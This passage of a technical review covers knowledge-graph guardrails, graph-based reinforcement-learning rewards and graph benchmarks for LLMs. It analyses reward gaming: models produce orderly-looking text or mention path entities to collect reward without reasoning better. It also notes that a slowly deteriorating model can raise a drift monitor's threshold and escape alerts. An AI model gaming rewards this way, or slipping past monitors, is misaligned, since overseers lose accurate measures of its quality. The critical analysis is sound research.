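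*Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026) builds an ontology's rules into the tools an LLM agent uses. A prescribing tool built this way could reject any order that lacked a drug, a dose or a patient, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Both approaches need a validating schema, since a system using a semantic one might infer that a missing dose exists somewhere rather than flag the omission. Even a validating check is limited by its rules and records. Confirming that the agent retrieved the medication list, for example, won't reveal that the patient also takes an unlisted painkiller bought without a prescription.

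### Block, flag or pass

SecureGARD does not run an action until it has verified the necessary facts. This is reasonable for an order that can wait a few seconds while the agent looks something up. It is harder to decide what to do about claims in an answer, because the missing fact may not be in the graph.

Alber and colleagues treat claims they can't verify as potential misinformation. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar policy for a medical guardrail that is a trained language model and doesn't rely on a graph. The guardrail labels an answer "safe" only if the available information supports that judgment, and "unsafe" if missing or conflicting information leaves a significant safety concern unresolved.

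A simple calculation shows when blocking makes sense. Let $q$ be the probability that an unknown claim is harmful, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful claim through and $B$ the cost of blocking a good one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$qH > (1-q)B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If passing a harmful claim does 50 times as much damage as blocking a good one, blocking is better once more than about 2% of unknown claims are harmful. This favours strict policies for subjects such as drug doses. But if the graph doesn't cover a rare emergency, a strict guardrail may withhold correct advice to go to hospital, so $B$, the damage from blocking a good claim, is not always small.

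Letting through claims that the graph doesn't cover keeps the system useful, but it also lets through any that are false. Users may also assume that the program has checked everything they see, unless a label such as "no evidence found" marks the claims it couldn't check.

Flagging an answer leaves the decision to a person, and Basu and Huynh describe proposals to use flags to direct human review. The reviewers' workload depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If 2% of answers are harmful, a reviewer using the automatic screen would read about 31 flagged answers for each harmful one. At one minute per answer, reviewing the flagged answers among 1,000 would take more than nine hours. Reviewers who find that nearly every alarm is false may also start to approve answers without reading them carefully.

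A second source of evidence can reduce the number of unknown claims, because retrieved text may support a claim that is missing from the graph. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) compares each claim with both retrieved text and a biomedical graph, then combines the results into one confidence score. But a low score may not show whether the evidence contradicts the claim or is simply lacking, and a guardrail should respond differently in each case. It could block "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" because the graph records an interaction, but send "Paracetamol is safe with warfarin" to a pharmacist because the graph records nothing about that combination.

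## Can a graph guide how a model is trained?

A guardrail leaves the model unchanged, so the model can repeat the same mistake. Developers can also use a graph earlier, during training. A program turns paths from the graph into practice questions, and can score the model's reasoning by comparing it with the path used to create each question. The trained model can then answer without looking anything up, but the facts it has learned are parametric knowledge, so nobody can trace an answer to a particular triple.

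### Learning from examples and from rewards

Developers usually adapt a language model to a subject in one of two ways, or combine them. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect questions with worked answers and train the model to give a higher probability to each token of those answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, so it picks up their style as well as their facts.

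In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. If the answers earn rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

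Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. Experts could grade every step, but this would be expensive for thousands of answers. Comparing the model's reasoning with a path from a graph is cheaper, because software can do it.

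### From paths to questions and rewards

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses paths from UMLS for both purposes. Its questions come from a method described in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (Dedhia, Kansal and Jha, 2025), which argues that a model should learn a field's basic facts first and then combine them. A graph suits this approach because its long paths are chains of single triples.

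A program picks a path, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question. In the earlier medical graph, the path warfarin → interacts with → ibuprofen → treats → pain might become "A patient on warfarin wants something for pain. Which of these drugs should the doctor avoid?" Each question comes with the path and a written explanation of the correct answer.

Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. They used 19,660 of them to fine-tune Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions based on paths of two to five hops, so some of its paths are longer than any in the training data.

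The reward has two parts. The first depends on whether the final answer $\hat{a}$ matches the correct answer $a^*$:

$$R_{\text{bin}} = \begin{cases} 0.1 & \text{if } \hat{a} = a^* \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second depends on how many of the path's entities appear in the model's reasoning. If $T(r)$ is the set of tokens in the reasoning and $T(P)$ the set of tokens for the entities on the path, then

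$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|},$$

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{at least two matches}],\; 1.5\big).$$

The program reduces $R_{\text{path}}$ if the reasoning is repetitive, then adds the two parts together.

### When a wrong answer earns more than a right one

The example path has three entities: warfarin, ibuprofen and pain. If each name is one token and the reasoning is not repetitive, the total rewards are:

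| Path entities named | Path reward | Total if the answer is right | Total if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Two | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The reward is sometimes higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. A wrong answer that names every entity on the path earns −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer that names none earns 0.1. This happens only when the wrong answer names many more of the path's entities, since a right answer earns 1.1 more than a wrong one that names the same entities. On paths as short as those in the training set, a right answer that names at least two entities always earns more than a wrong one. The risk is greatest when the model can reach the right answer by good reasoning that doesn't follow the path.

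GRPO makes the problem worse when it compares only two answers per question, as it did with Kansal and Jha's model. The mean of two different rewards lies halfway between them, so each reward is one standard deviation from the mean. If the wrong answer earns 0.5 and the right one 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. Rewards of 1.6 and −1 would produce advantages of the same size. Training therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as it would push towards the right one if the rewards clearly favoured it.

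A more common problem may be that both answers are wrong. With a reward for correctness alone, they would score the same, so neither would become more likely. With the path reward, the wrong answer that mentions more of the path's entities gets an advantage of +1.

An appendix to Kansal and Jha's paper describes the calculation differently. There, the program extracts triples from the reasoning, checks them against the path, and computes a weighted sum of the parts of the reward. The appendix doesn't give the weights, so the worked figures use the formula and constants in the main text. In both versions, a wrong answer can still earn the path reward.

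*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, May 2026) trains a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds a path reward of up to 0.8 only if the answer is right. It also subtracts up to 1 for excessive length, because a model can otherwise learn to ramble until it happens to mention the path's terms. Even with the full length penalty, a right answer scores at least 0, while a wrong one scores at most −1. A wrong answer therefore can't outscore a right one, but a model that reasons well and makes a mistake at the last step gets no credit for its reasoning.

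### How much the path reward adds

After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Kansal and Jha's 14-billion-parameter model answered 83.62% of the ICD-Bench questions correctly. It scored 75.95% when they used all 24,660 training questions for fine-tuning and skipped reinforcement learning. The gain was 7.5 percentage points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, neither of which appeared in training. On the questions rated hardest, accuracy rose from 48.93% to 56.75%. Shuffling the wrong options lowered the overall score by only 1.17 points, so the model wasn't relying much on their order.

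These comparisons show the effect of adding reinforcement learning, and the path reward was only one part of it. Kansal and Jha separated the parts in experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 64.98% |
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for the path only | 79.29% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for right answers only | 79.46% |
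| Fine-tuning, then a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones | 79.54% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for the path and for right answers | 68.03% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for the path and right answers, and a penalty for wrong ones | 82.20% |

Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones raised accuracy by 8.68 points over fine-tuning. Adding the path reward raised it by another 2.66 points, or about 98 of the 3,675 questions. About three quarters of the total gain therefore required no comparison with a path, although the questions still came from the graph.

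A difference of 98 questions is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, but it could reflect variation between training runs. The path reward's effect also varied across training setups. When wrong answers carried no penalty, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, to below the level of fine-tuning alone. Kansal and Jha also tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, on three amounts of data. Each time, the version with the path reward scored lower than the version that rewarded only right answers, by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

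They report using ICD-Bench for all their evaluations, so they presumably also chose the winning reward by its score on the test questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is. They didn't report results for a 14-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its answers were right, so the full 7.67-point gain at that size can't be credited to the path reward.

Fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique known as LoRA, while reinforcement learning updated all the weights. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to those added weights, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.75%, worse than with fine-tuning alone. A model with all its weights fine-tuned would have been a useful comparison, since some of the gain from reinforcement learning might come from changing more of the model.

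Stephen and Jha found a smaller effect. They built a graph of 19,755 triples from a single neuroscience textbook, using language models to extract and check the facts. Qwen3 14B averaged 78.1% on questions of three to five hops before training, 87.3% after fine-tuning, and 89.5% after reinforcement learning with the path reward. Reinforcement learning added 2.0 points at three hops, 1.6 at four and 3.2 at five. They didn't test a reward for answers alone, so it's unclear how much of the 2.2-point average gain came from rewarding paths.

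### Does a longer path need more reasoning?

Kansal and Jha interpret the gains on longer paths as evidence that the model learned to combine facts. The model did best on five-hop questions, with an accuracy of 89.33%, while that of the large general models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro levelled off or fell as paths grew longer.

This result could also mean that the five-hop questions don't require five steps. A model that occasionally makes a mistake at each step should do worse on longer chains, so accuracy that rises with path length suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty.

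One of the paper's examples supports this. A 17-year-old girl with a bone cancer called Ewing's sarcoma is losing weight during chemotherapy, and the question is what her doctor should consider most carefully before trying to build up her muscles. The five-hop path behind the question passes through brain tumours and a drug called hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the model's output. The output says that the doctor might prescribe an anabolic steroid, which can harm a fetus, so the patient would need contraception. This is the correct option, and the reasoning is more direct than the path.

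The same explanation states that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", which is false. Neither part of the reward would have caught this, because the final answer is right and the program checks only whether the statements contain the path's entities.

### Counting words and checking claims

The reward formula can't detect false statements about the path's own entities either. If the model writes, "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so it is a good choice for pain," the sentence earns the full 1.5 for reasoning because it contains all three entities on the example path, even though it contradicts the path's first triple. Kansal and Jha also tested a reward that compared the words of the model's reasoning with those of a reference explanation. They acknowledge that this reward doesn't verify the connections between entities, and the same is true of their path reward.

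Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding reasoning that looked orderly, giving points for exceeding a minimum length, for words such as "first" and "therefore", and for numbered lists. Models learned to produce these features without reasoning better. When this reward was combined with the path reward, the reference-explanation reward and a reward for correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 55.21%, almost 10 percentage points below where it started. Counting the path's entities is harder to exploit than counting words like "therefore", but it still measures which words the model uses.

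Giving the path reward only for right answers doesn't solve this problem. After training, Stephen and Jha still found cases where the model named the right entities but gave the wrong relation between them, such as saying that one brain structure inhibits another when the first only modulates the second. Their path reward counts entities, so choosing the wrong verb doesn't lower it.

They also present one answer as closely following a path from local nerve cells through the cerebellum to voluntary movement. The printed reasoning never mentions the cerebellum or identifies the nerve cells, and mostly rules out the other options. They say the model follows the path "implicitly" and leave a systematic check of its reasoning to future work. Without that check, the case for path rewards rests on the accuracy of the answers, and a model can reach correct answers without following the path.

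*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts the relation. Its reward is the F1 score of the model's answers plus a weighted path score, which is the share of the path's triples whose first entity, relation and second entity all appear somewhere in the model's reasoning. This is stricter, but string matching can't recognize a denial. "It is a myth that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin" contains all three parts of the triple, as would a passage that mentioned them in unrelated sentences.

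Their system, based on Llama 3.1 8B, did very well on the Freebase questions used to test constrained decoding. It answered 86.6% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5 given the same questions and graph data. Unlike Kansal and Jha's model, it reads part of the graph along with each question, so it learns to search a graph more than to remember one.

A stricter approach is to check the claims themselves. *Lung-R1* (2026) describes training a model to diagnose lung disease with a three-part reward. Half the reward depends on the diagnosis. A quarter depends on whether the graph supports the medical claims in the reasoning, which a program extracts and labels as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. The last quarter depends on whether the reasoning uses relations consistently and in the right direction. A claim such as "warfarin treats ibuprofen" could then lose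 marks that it would keep under a word count.

With this reward, errors in extracting and matching claims affect training. If the checker often rejects a true claim because the graph words it differently, the model will learn to avoid the claim or copy the graph's wording. The reward also doesn't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong diagnosis with perfectly supported reasoning scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as a right diagnosis with no supported reasoning.

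### Choosing which path to reward

All of these rewards require knowing the right path. Kansal and Jha know it because they start with a path and generate the question from it. For questions that people wrote, developers usually know only the answer, and several paths may lead to it.

*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. The path *sibling → nationality* answers it properly, but the shorter path *nationality*, which gives the person's own nationality, will often reach the same answer. A program that rewards every path to the right answer will teach the model to use both paths.

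Gao and colleagues train a small network to score the paths. It groups all the paths that reach a given answer and has to ensure only that the group as a whole scores well, so it can give some of them low scores. It also penalizes each path $z$ according to the share of wrong entities it reaches:

$$\xi_z = 1 - \frac{\text{correct answers that } z \text{ reaches}}{\text{all entities that } z \text{ reaches}}$$

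For the question "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?", a path that starts at pain and follows *treats* backwards reaches both ibuprofen and paracetamol. Only ibuprofen is correct, so the path's penalty is $\xi_z = 0.5$. The path from warfarin through *interacts with* reaches only ibuprofen among the painkillers, so its penalty is 0. In the sibling example, both paths might have a penalty of 0, and the network must learn the difference from other questions in which siblings have different nationalities.

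A language model then learns to write paths that score well. As in the neuroscience study, a path earns a reward only if it reaches a correct answer. A program checks this by following each path through the graph, which avoids the problem with counting words. A path that names the wrong relation leads to different entities, and the model can't earn a reward by mentioning a relation only to deny it.

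Gao and colleagues checked how often the network ranked the reference path first for training questions that had several paths to the right answer. It did so for 90.2% of WebQSP questions and 71.8% of CWQ questions, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model, did so for 88.6% and 56.5%. The network outperformed GPT-4o on the harder CWQ questions, but it still ranked another path first for more than a quarter of them.

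The full system had an F1 of 81.9% on WebQSP and 62.8% on CWQ. When Gao and colleagues kept the first stage of training but gave every path that reached an answer the same reward in the second, F1 fell by 1.3 and 1.8 points. When they removed the learned scores from both stages, it fell by 4.1 and 3.3 points. Choosing the right paths evidently improves the answers, but only modestly.

A graph can also supply a reward without a reference path or a known answer. *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to diagnose diseases from a patient's symptoms, using a graph whose triples state which disease causes which symptom. For each patient, a program starts random walks at the recorded symptoms. The walks follow links through the graph and occasionally return to the start. The more often they reach a disease, the higher its score. The program combines this score with a second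 one, which a neural network computes from the graph, for how similar the disease is to the symptoms. The model's reward is the combined score of the disease it names.

Across seven small models, this worked better than rewards based on the preferences of GPT-4o-mini. The average gain in accuracy over those rewards ranged from 1.2 to 10.7 points on four sets of Chinese medical dialogues. But simply choosing the disease with the highest graph score was more accurate than any of the trained models:

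| Dataset | Best model trained on graph rewards | Highest graph score |
|---|---|---|
| GMD | 71.1% | 79.1% |
| DXY | 73.1% | 82.5% |
| MZ | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| MED-D | 38.0% | 80.5% |

On MED-D, which covers 20 diseases and 351 symptoms, the models learned very little of the information in the graph. For a task this narrow, consulting the graph directly would be better, and would also let a doctor see the links behind the diagnosis. The graph's own accuracy depends on its coverage. On DXY, it fell to 52.4% when Yan and colleagues substituted a medical graph with only about 53% of the relevant links.

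### Training and testing on the same graph

In Kansal and Jha's experiments, one graph supplied the training questions, the path reward and the test. If the graph wrongly recorded ibuprofen as safe with warfarin, the questions would teach the mistake, the reward would reinforce it and the test could mark it correct. A high score shows that the model has learned what the graph contains. Whether the model has become better at medicine depends on the quality of the graph and on how well the generated questions represent real cases.

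The training and test questions also overlap. Kansal and Jha describe a strict separation of paths and entities in the main text, but explain in an appendix that they deliberately allowed individual entities and triples to appear in both sets. Most test questions share at least one triple with a training question. Only 1.0% share a chain of three triples, and the model did slightly worse on those (78.4%) than on questions with no shared triples (82.0%). This is good evidence that the model did not succeed by memorizing whole chains, but it doesn't show how the model would do on questions from another source.

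An earlier study, *Brittleness and Promise* (Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), tested this kind of transfer, with discouraging results. The researchers trained language models to score paths, whereas the usual method uses paths to score a model's reasoning. Each model read a hospital patient's notes and judged which UMLS paths led from the findings to the correct diagnosis. The idea was that judging a path should be easier than finding one, and that a model that learned to judge well might also diagnose better.

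Khatwani and colleagues created 27,535 examples from 326 patients' notes. They tried five versions of the task and eight training methods on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With some combinations, the models judged paths well, but the skill carried over only weakly to summarizing patients' diagnoses and answering questions from MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. One possible reason is that they labelled any path of up to two hops as correct if it ended at the patient's diagnosis, so the training data could include the kind of misleading path that Gao and colleagues try to remove.

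Kansal and Jha instead attribute the weak transfer to the lack of a curriculum that teaches simple facts before combinations, and state that their own method overcomes the problem. Their results don't establish this. Khatwani and colleagues measured transfer to tasks not generated from the graph, whereas Kansal and Jha tested on more questions from the same source as their training data. Their better results could come from the curriculum, from using the graph as the judge, or from an easier test. Testing their model on MedQA before and after reinforcement learning would be a much fairer comparison.

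The neuroscience study has the same limitation, which Stephen and Jha acknowledge. Their model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.8 points on average, but all the questions came from a graph of one textbook, and Gemini had no training on that graph. They leave open how their model would handle open-ended questions or facts the book doesn't cover.

### Building graphs and concepts into the model

Training on graph questions changes only a model's weights, but researchers have also built graphs into the model's design. ERNIE (2019) combined its input text with lists of numbers representing entities in a knowledge graph. Similar models followed, including K-BERT and CoLAKE. CoLAKE's developers trained it from scratch on a combined network of words and facts. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) reports that most of these methods were designed for models that encode text rather than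 write it, and that many required changes to a model's internal layers.

When a model is trained on a knowledge graph, an overseer can't read which facts it absorbed, as with any knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Correcting a triple in the graph later doesn't update what the model learned.

Barmettler and colleagues keep the graph outside the model and do not change the model's weights. When a prompt mentions an entity, such as Albert Einstein, their system finds it in Wikidata and collects up to 100 of its neighbours. A small network compresses these into between one and 20 vectors, which are lists of numbers in the same format the model uses for words. The system inserts the vectors after Einstein's name, and the model processes them as if they were extra words.

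Barmettler and colleagues trained the small network on sentences cut off just before a fact, such as "Albert Einstein wore a bushy". They adjusted the network until its vectors helped the model complete these sentences. After training, they can calculate the vectors for every entity and store them in a lookup table.

They tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, using sentences from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as recalled if each token of the correct name was among the model's ten most probable choices at that point. The model recalled 19.5% of the facts unaided and 32.4% with the triples written out as text, which took up about 130 tokens on average. It recalled 61.1% with a single vector and 72.5% with 15 vectors.

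Larger models make better use of text. Llama 2 7B recalled 90.6% of the facts when the triples were written out, but Barmettler and colleagues didn't test vectors on any model that size. With ten vectors, the small model's first choice on WebQSP questions was correct only 7.6% of the time, up from 0%. The method clearly gets facts into a very weak model, but there is little evidence about what it would add to a strong one.

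If someone corrects a triple in Wikidata, ConceptFormer can recalculate that entity's vectors without retraining the language model. But people can't read the vectors that replace the triples, so a pharmacist couldn't check whether they preserve a fact like (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). Writing the triples into the prompt takes more space, but it lets people see exactly what the model received.

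Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck language model, scores its next token partly through named concepts. A person can see how much each concept added to a token's score and change that amount without retraining the model. They know the immediate effect on the score exactly. For example, suppose the concept "anticoagulants" adds 1.5 to the score of "ibuprofen". Removing this contribution divides the odds of "ibuprofen", relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect, by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

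Steerling-8B's concepts contain no relations, so an editor can't use them to correct one false statement about ibuprofen without affecting the true ones. Turning down "anticoagulants" would make "ibuprofen" less likely in both warnings and recommendations. Other concepts, such as "painkillers", and the unnamed part of the score can also still raise the word's probability.

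## How can a graph test what a model knows and track changes?

A program can test a model's parametric knowledge, which nobody can read directly, by turning a graph's triples into questions and checking the model's answers against the graph. ICD-Bench, which Kansal and Jha used to measure the effect of path rewards, is one such test. Repeating a test after an update can show what has changed, if the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs on the same model.

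### Turning triples into questions

The triple (ibuprofen, treats, pain) can become an open question, "What does ibuprofen treat?", or a yes/no question, "Does ibuprofen treat pain?" A yes/no test also needs questions based on false statements, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always answering "yes".

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *KGLens*, a testing system from Apple, take false answers from other triples with the same relation. Let $T(s,p)$ be all the answers the graph records for subject $s$ and relation $p$, and $C(p)$ all the answers it records for that relation with any subject. The program picks a false answer at random from

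$$C(p) \setminus T(s,p).$$

Suppose the medical graph also contained (warfarin, treats, blood clots) and (paracetamol, treats, fever). The method would then use blood clots and fever as false answers for ibuprofen. "Does ibuprofen treat blood clots?" is a good question because it is plausible and the answer is no. But ibuprofen does treat fever, so a model that said so would be marked wrong. The method assumes that any fact missing from the graph is false (the closed-world assumption), which is only safe if the graph is nearly complete for that relation. Zheng and colleagues reduce the risk by checking all of Wikidata, not just the smaller graph they are testing.

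Multiple-choice tests are harder when the wrong options resemble the right one. *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a program that looks for wrong options within five hops of the right answer in the graph. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) uses graph paths to replace the wrong options in existing medical tests with more confusing ones.

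Searching for wrong options close to the right answer also makes it more likely that one of them is true. For "Which painkiller interacts with warfarin?", both ibuprofen and aspirin are correct, so aspirin can't serve as a wrong option. In *KNIGHT* (2026), a language model checks each question against five criteria, such as whether the marked answer follows from the graph path alone. None of the criteria requires the other options to be false, so a question that offered both drugs and marked only ibuprofen as correct could pass.

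Questions that follow longer paths through the graph can test whether a model combines facts. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) has a language model write a question that takes a set number of triples to answer, along with a database query for Wikidata. If the model writes the query correctly, it retrieves every right answer, so the test can include questions with several.

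### Finding weak spots with KGLens

Asking about every triple several times is expensive, so KGLens concentrates on triples that the model seems likely to get wrong. It represents the error rate $\theta$ for each triple by a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

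Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at 1. A wrong answer adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a right answer adds 1 to $\beta$. If the model denies that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, the estimated error rate for that triple rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The program makes the same change to neighbouring triples, such as (ibuprofen, treats, pain), because a model that gets one fact about a drug wrong may get others wrong too. In each round, the program draws a random value from every triple's distribution and asks the model about the triples with the highest values. In a simulation, this method was as accurate as going through the whole graph 4.5 times and used 65% as much computation.

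Zheng and colleagues tested ten models on Wikidata facts about countries, films and American basketball. GPT-4 wrote the questions and marked the open-ended answers. Five people reviewed a sample of 300 and found 97.7% of the questions clear, and 95.7% both clear and correctly marked.

The best models, all versions of GPT-4, got about 80% of the tested facts right more often than not, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Those models are now old, but the breakdown of their results is still useful. In the harder test on countries, which mixed yes/no and open questions, GPT-4 was always right on 71% of the facts, always wrong on 13%, and inconsistent on the other 16%. Asking each question only once would not have revealed that inconsistency.

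Each question comes from a triple, so a program can also group the results by entity, relation or date. GPT-4 did best on Austria and worst on Canada, with the gap coming from relations that included time zones, plug types and emergency numbers. Harder questions may explain part of the gap, because the test asked for every correct answer and Canada has several time zones. GPT-3.5 and one version of GPT-4 did worse on films released after 2020, close to when most of their training data ends.

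The overall scores need more caution. KGLens looks for facts the model gets wrong, so its score probably understates the share of the graph that the model knows. Different models also get different questions. The program marked refusals as errors, which helps explain why GPT-3.5-turbo scored slightly below much weaker models on the easy basketball questions. Each question covers only one hop, so the scores don't measure whether a model can combine facts.

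### Adding paths to existing questions

In *MultiHal*, Lavrinovics, Hose and colleagues (2025) started with questions instead of paths, collecting over 31,000 from seven tests of hallucination. Software then linked the entities in each question and its correct answer to Wikidata and searched for paths of up to two hops between them.

This produced 140,000 paths, many of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini narrowed them down and rated the remaining paths from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the path explicitly answered the question. Lavrinovics and colleagues kept the paths rated 4 or 5, which left 25,900 paths for 7,095 questions, and translated everything from English into five other European languages. Over three quarters of the original questions dropped out, so the test mostly covers questions that Wikidata can answer.

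They then gave three models the questions with and without a path, and measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference answer. Average similarity rose by 0.12 to 0.36, depending on the model and language. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash varied widely by subject:

| Questions | Without a path | With a path |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, science and technology | 0.316 | 0.709 |
| HaluEval, general knowledge | 0.539 | 0.776 |
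| DefAn, Nobel Prizes | 0.769 | 0.764 |
| HaluBench, medical research | 0.645 | 0.167 |

The gains show that models can use an answer they are given, but not that a system could find the right path by itself. The search started from the correct answer, which isn't available when an ordinary user asks a question, and the judge favoured paths that stated that answer.

The fall in Gemini's score on medical research has at least two possible causes. Wikidata is a poor source for such questions, and the similarity measure can give a short correct answer a low score if the reference answer is a full sentence. The same paths lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only 0.02, so Gemini's large drop reflects how it responded to the prompt as much as it reflects the graph.

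### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Yes/no and open questions can give different results about what a model knows. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They wrote 150 triples, turned each into ten differently worded sentences, and tested the models throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly.

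The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answers, but when asked about the old ones, they still accepted them as correct. The training text had never stated that the old answers were wrong.

Commercial models show a milder form of this. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week. The models wrongly accepted songs that had held that place a week earlier or later more often than they wrongly accepted other songs from the top ten. After a fact changes, a test should therefore include the old answer as a wrong option. For example, if the recommended dose of a drug has been halved, a model that states the new dose may still approve a prescription for the old one.

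### What fixed questions miss

A test can only reveal knowledge that someone thought to ask about, so an alternative is to ask the model for everything it knows about a subject. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, did this with 20 models and compared the resulting triples with Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured precision, the share of the model's triples that these sources support, and recall, the share of the sources' triples that the model's output covers.

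| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% |

Low recall doesn't prove that a model lacks the facts. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran with more reasoning effort, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, largely because it returned fewer empty answers and listed more facts. In a test by subject, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which may reflect training to protect privacy. When given 100 invented names, GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

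A program can build a whole graph this way by asking a model about one entity, then about each new entity that appears in the answers. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) presents a graph of 100 million triples drawn from GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) analyses that graph. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) offers a tool that builds such graphs for any model and topic. A reader browsing one of them can find errors that no test-writer would have anticipated. For example, a graph drawn from GPT-6-Luna places the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base, when they are near the top.

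Comparing two such graphs might seem an easy way to track changes, but the graphs vary even when the model stays the same. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built graphs of three topics from GPT-4.1-mini, ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero. They compared the sets of entity names $A$ and $B$ from each pair of runs:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

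The average was 0.33 for ancient Babylon and 0.51 for the German stock index. At 0.33, two graphs of equal size share only half of their names. The graphs' sizes were fairly stable. Much of the difference is in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", so a monitor that treated every missing name as lost knowledge would constantly raise false alarms.

GPTKB Studio reduces the problem by merging different names for the same thing. In one test on Babylon, it merged 1,195 names into 662 entities. But only 78% of sampled merges were correct, so a monitor would still need several runs before and after an update to tell a real change from noise.

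### Monitoring a model continuously

*Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures* (Gupta, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that runs on live news. The model turns new articles into a graph of triples, and a program with fixed rules and dictionaries builds a second graph from the same articles. Because the articles are new, the model can't have memorized them, so the monitor tracks how well the model extracts facts from text, not what it already knows.

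The monitor compares the graphs on three measures of structure:

- The instantiated class ratio (ICR) is the share of the ontology's entity types that the graph uses.
- The instantiated property ratio (IPR) is the share of its relations that the graph uses.
- Class instantiation (CI) measures how entities are spread over the hierarchy of types, giving less weight to types further down.

A separate hallucination score gives the share of extracted entities that fail a check, for example because they don't appear in the article. For each structural measure $M$, the monitor takes the gap between the model's graph and the rule-built graph, then adds up the gaps with weights $w_M$:

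$$A_t = \sum_M w_M\,\big|M(G_{\text{model},t}) - M(G_{\text{rules}})\big|$$

It raises an alert when

$$A_t > \mu + \lambda\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of past scores, and $\lambda$ sets the sensitivity. If past scores averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $\lambda = 2$ would put the threshold at 0.30. Because the threshold depends on past scores, a model that deteriorates slowly can raise it and avoid an alert. The proposal therefore also calls for tracking long-term trends.

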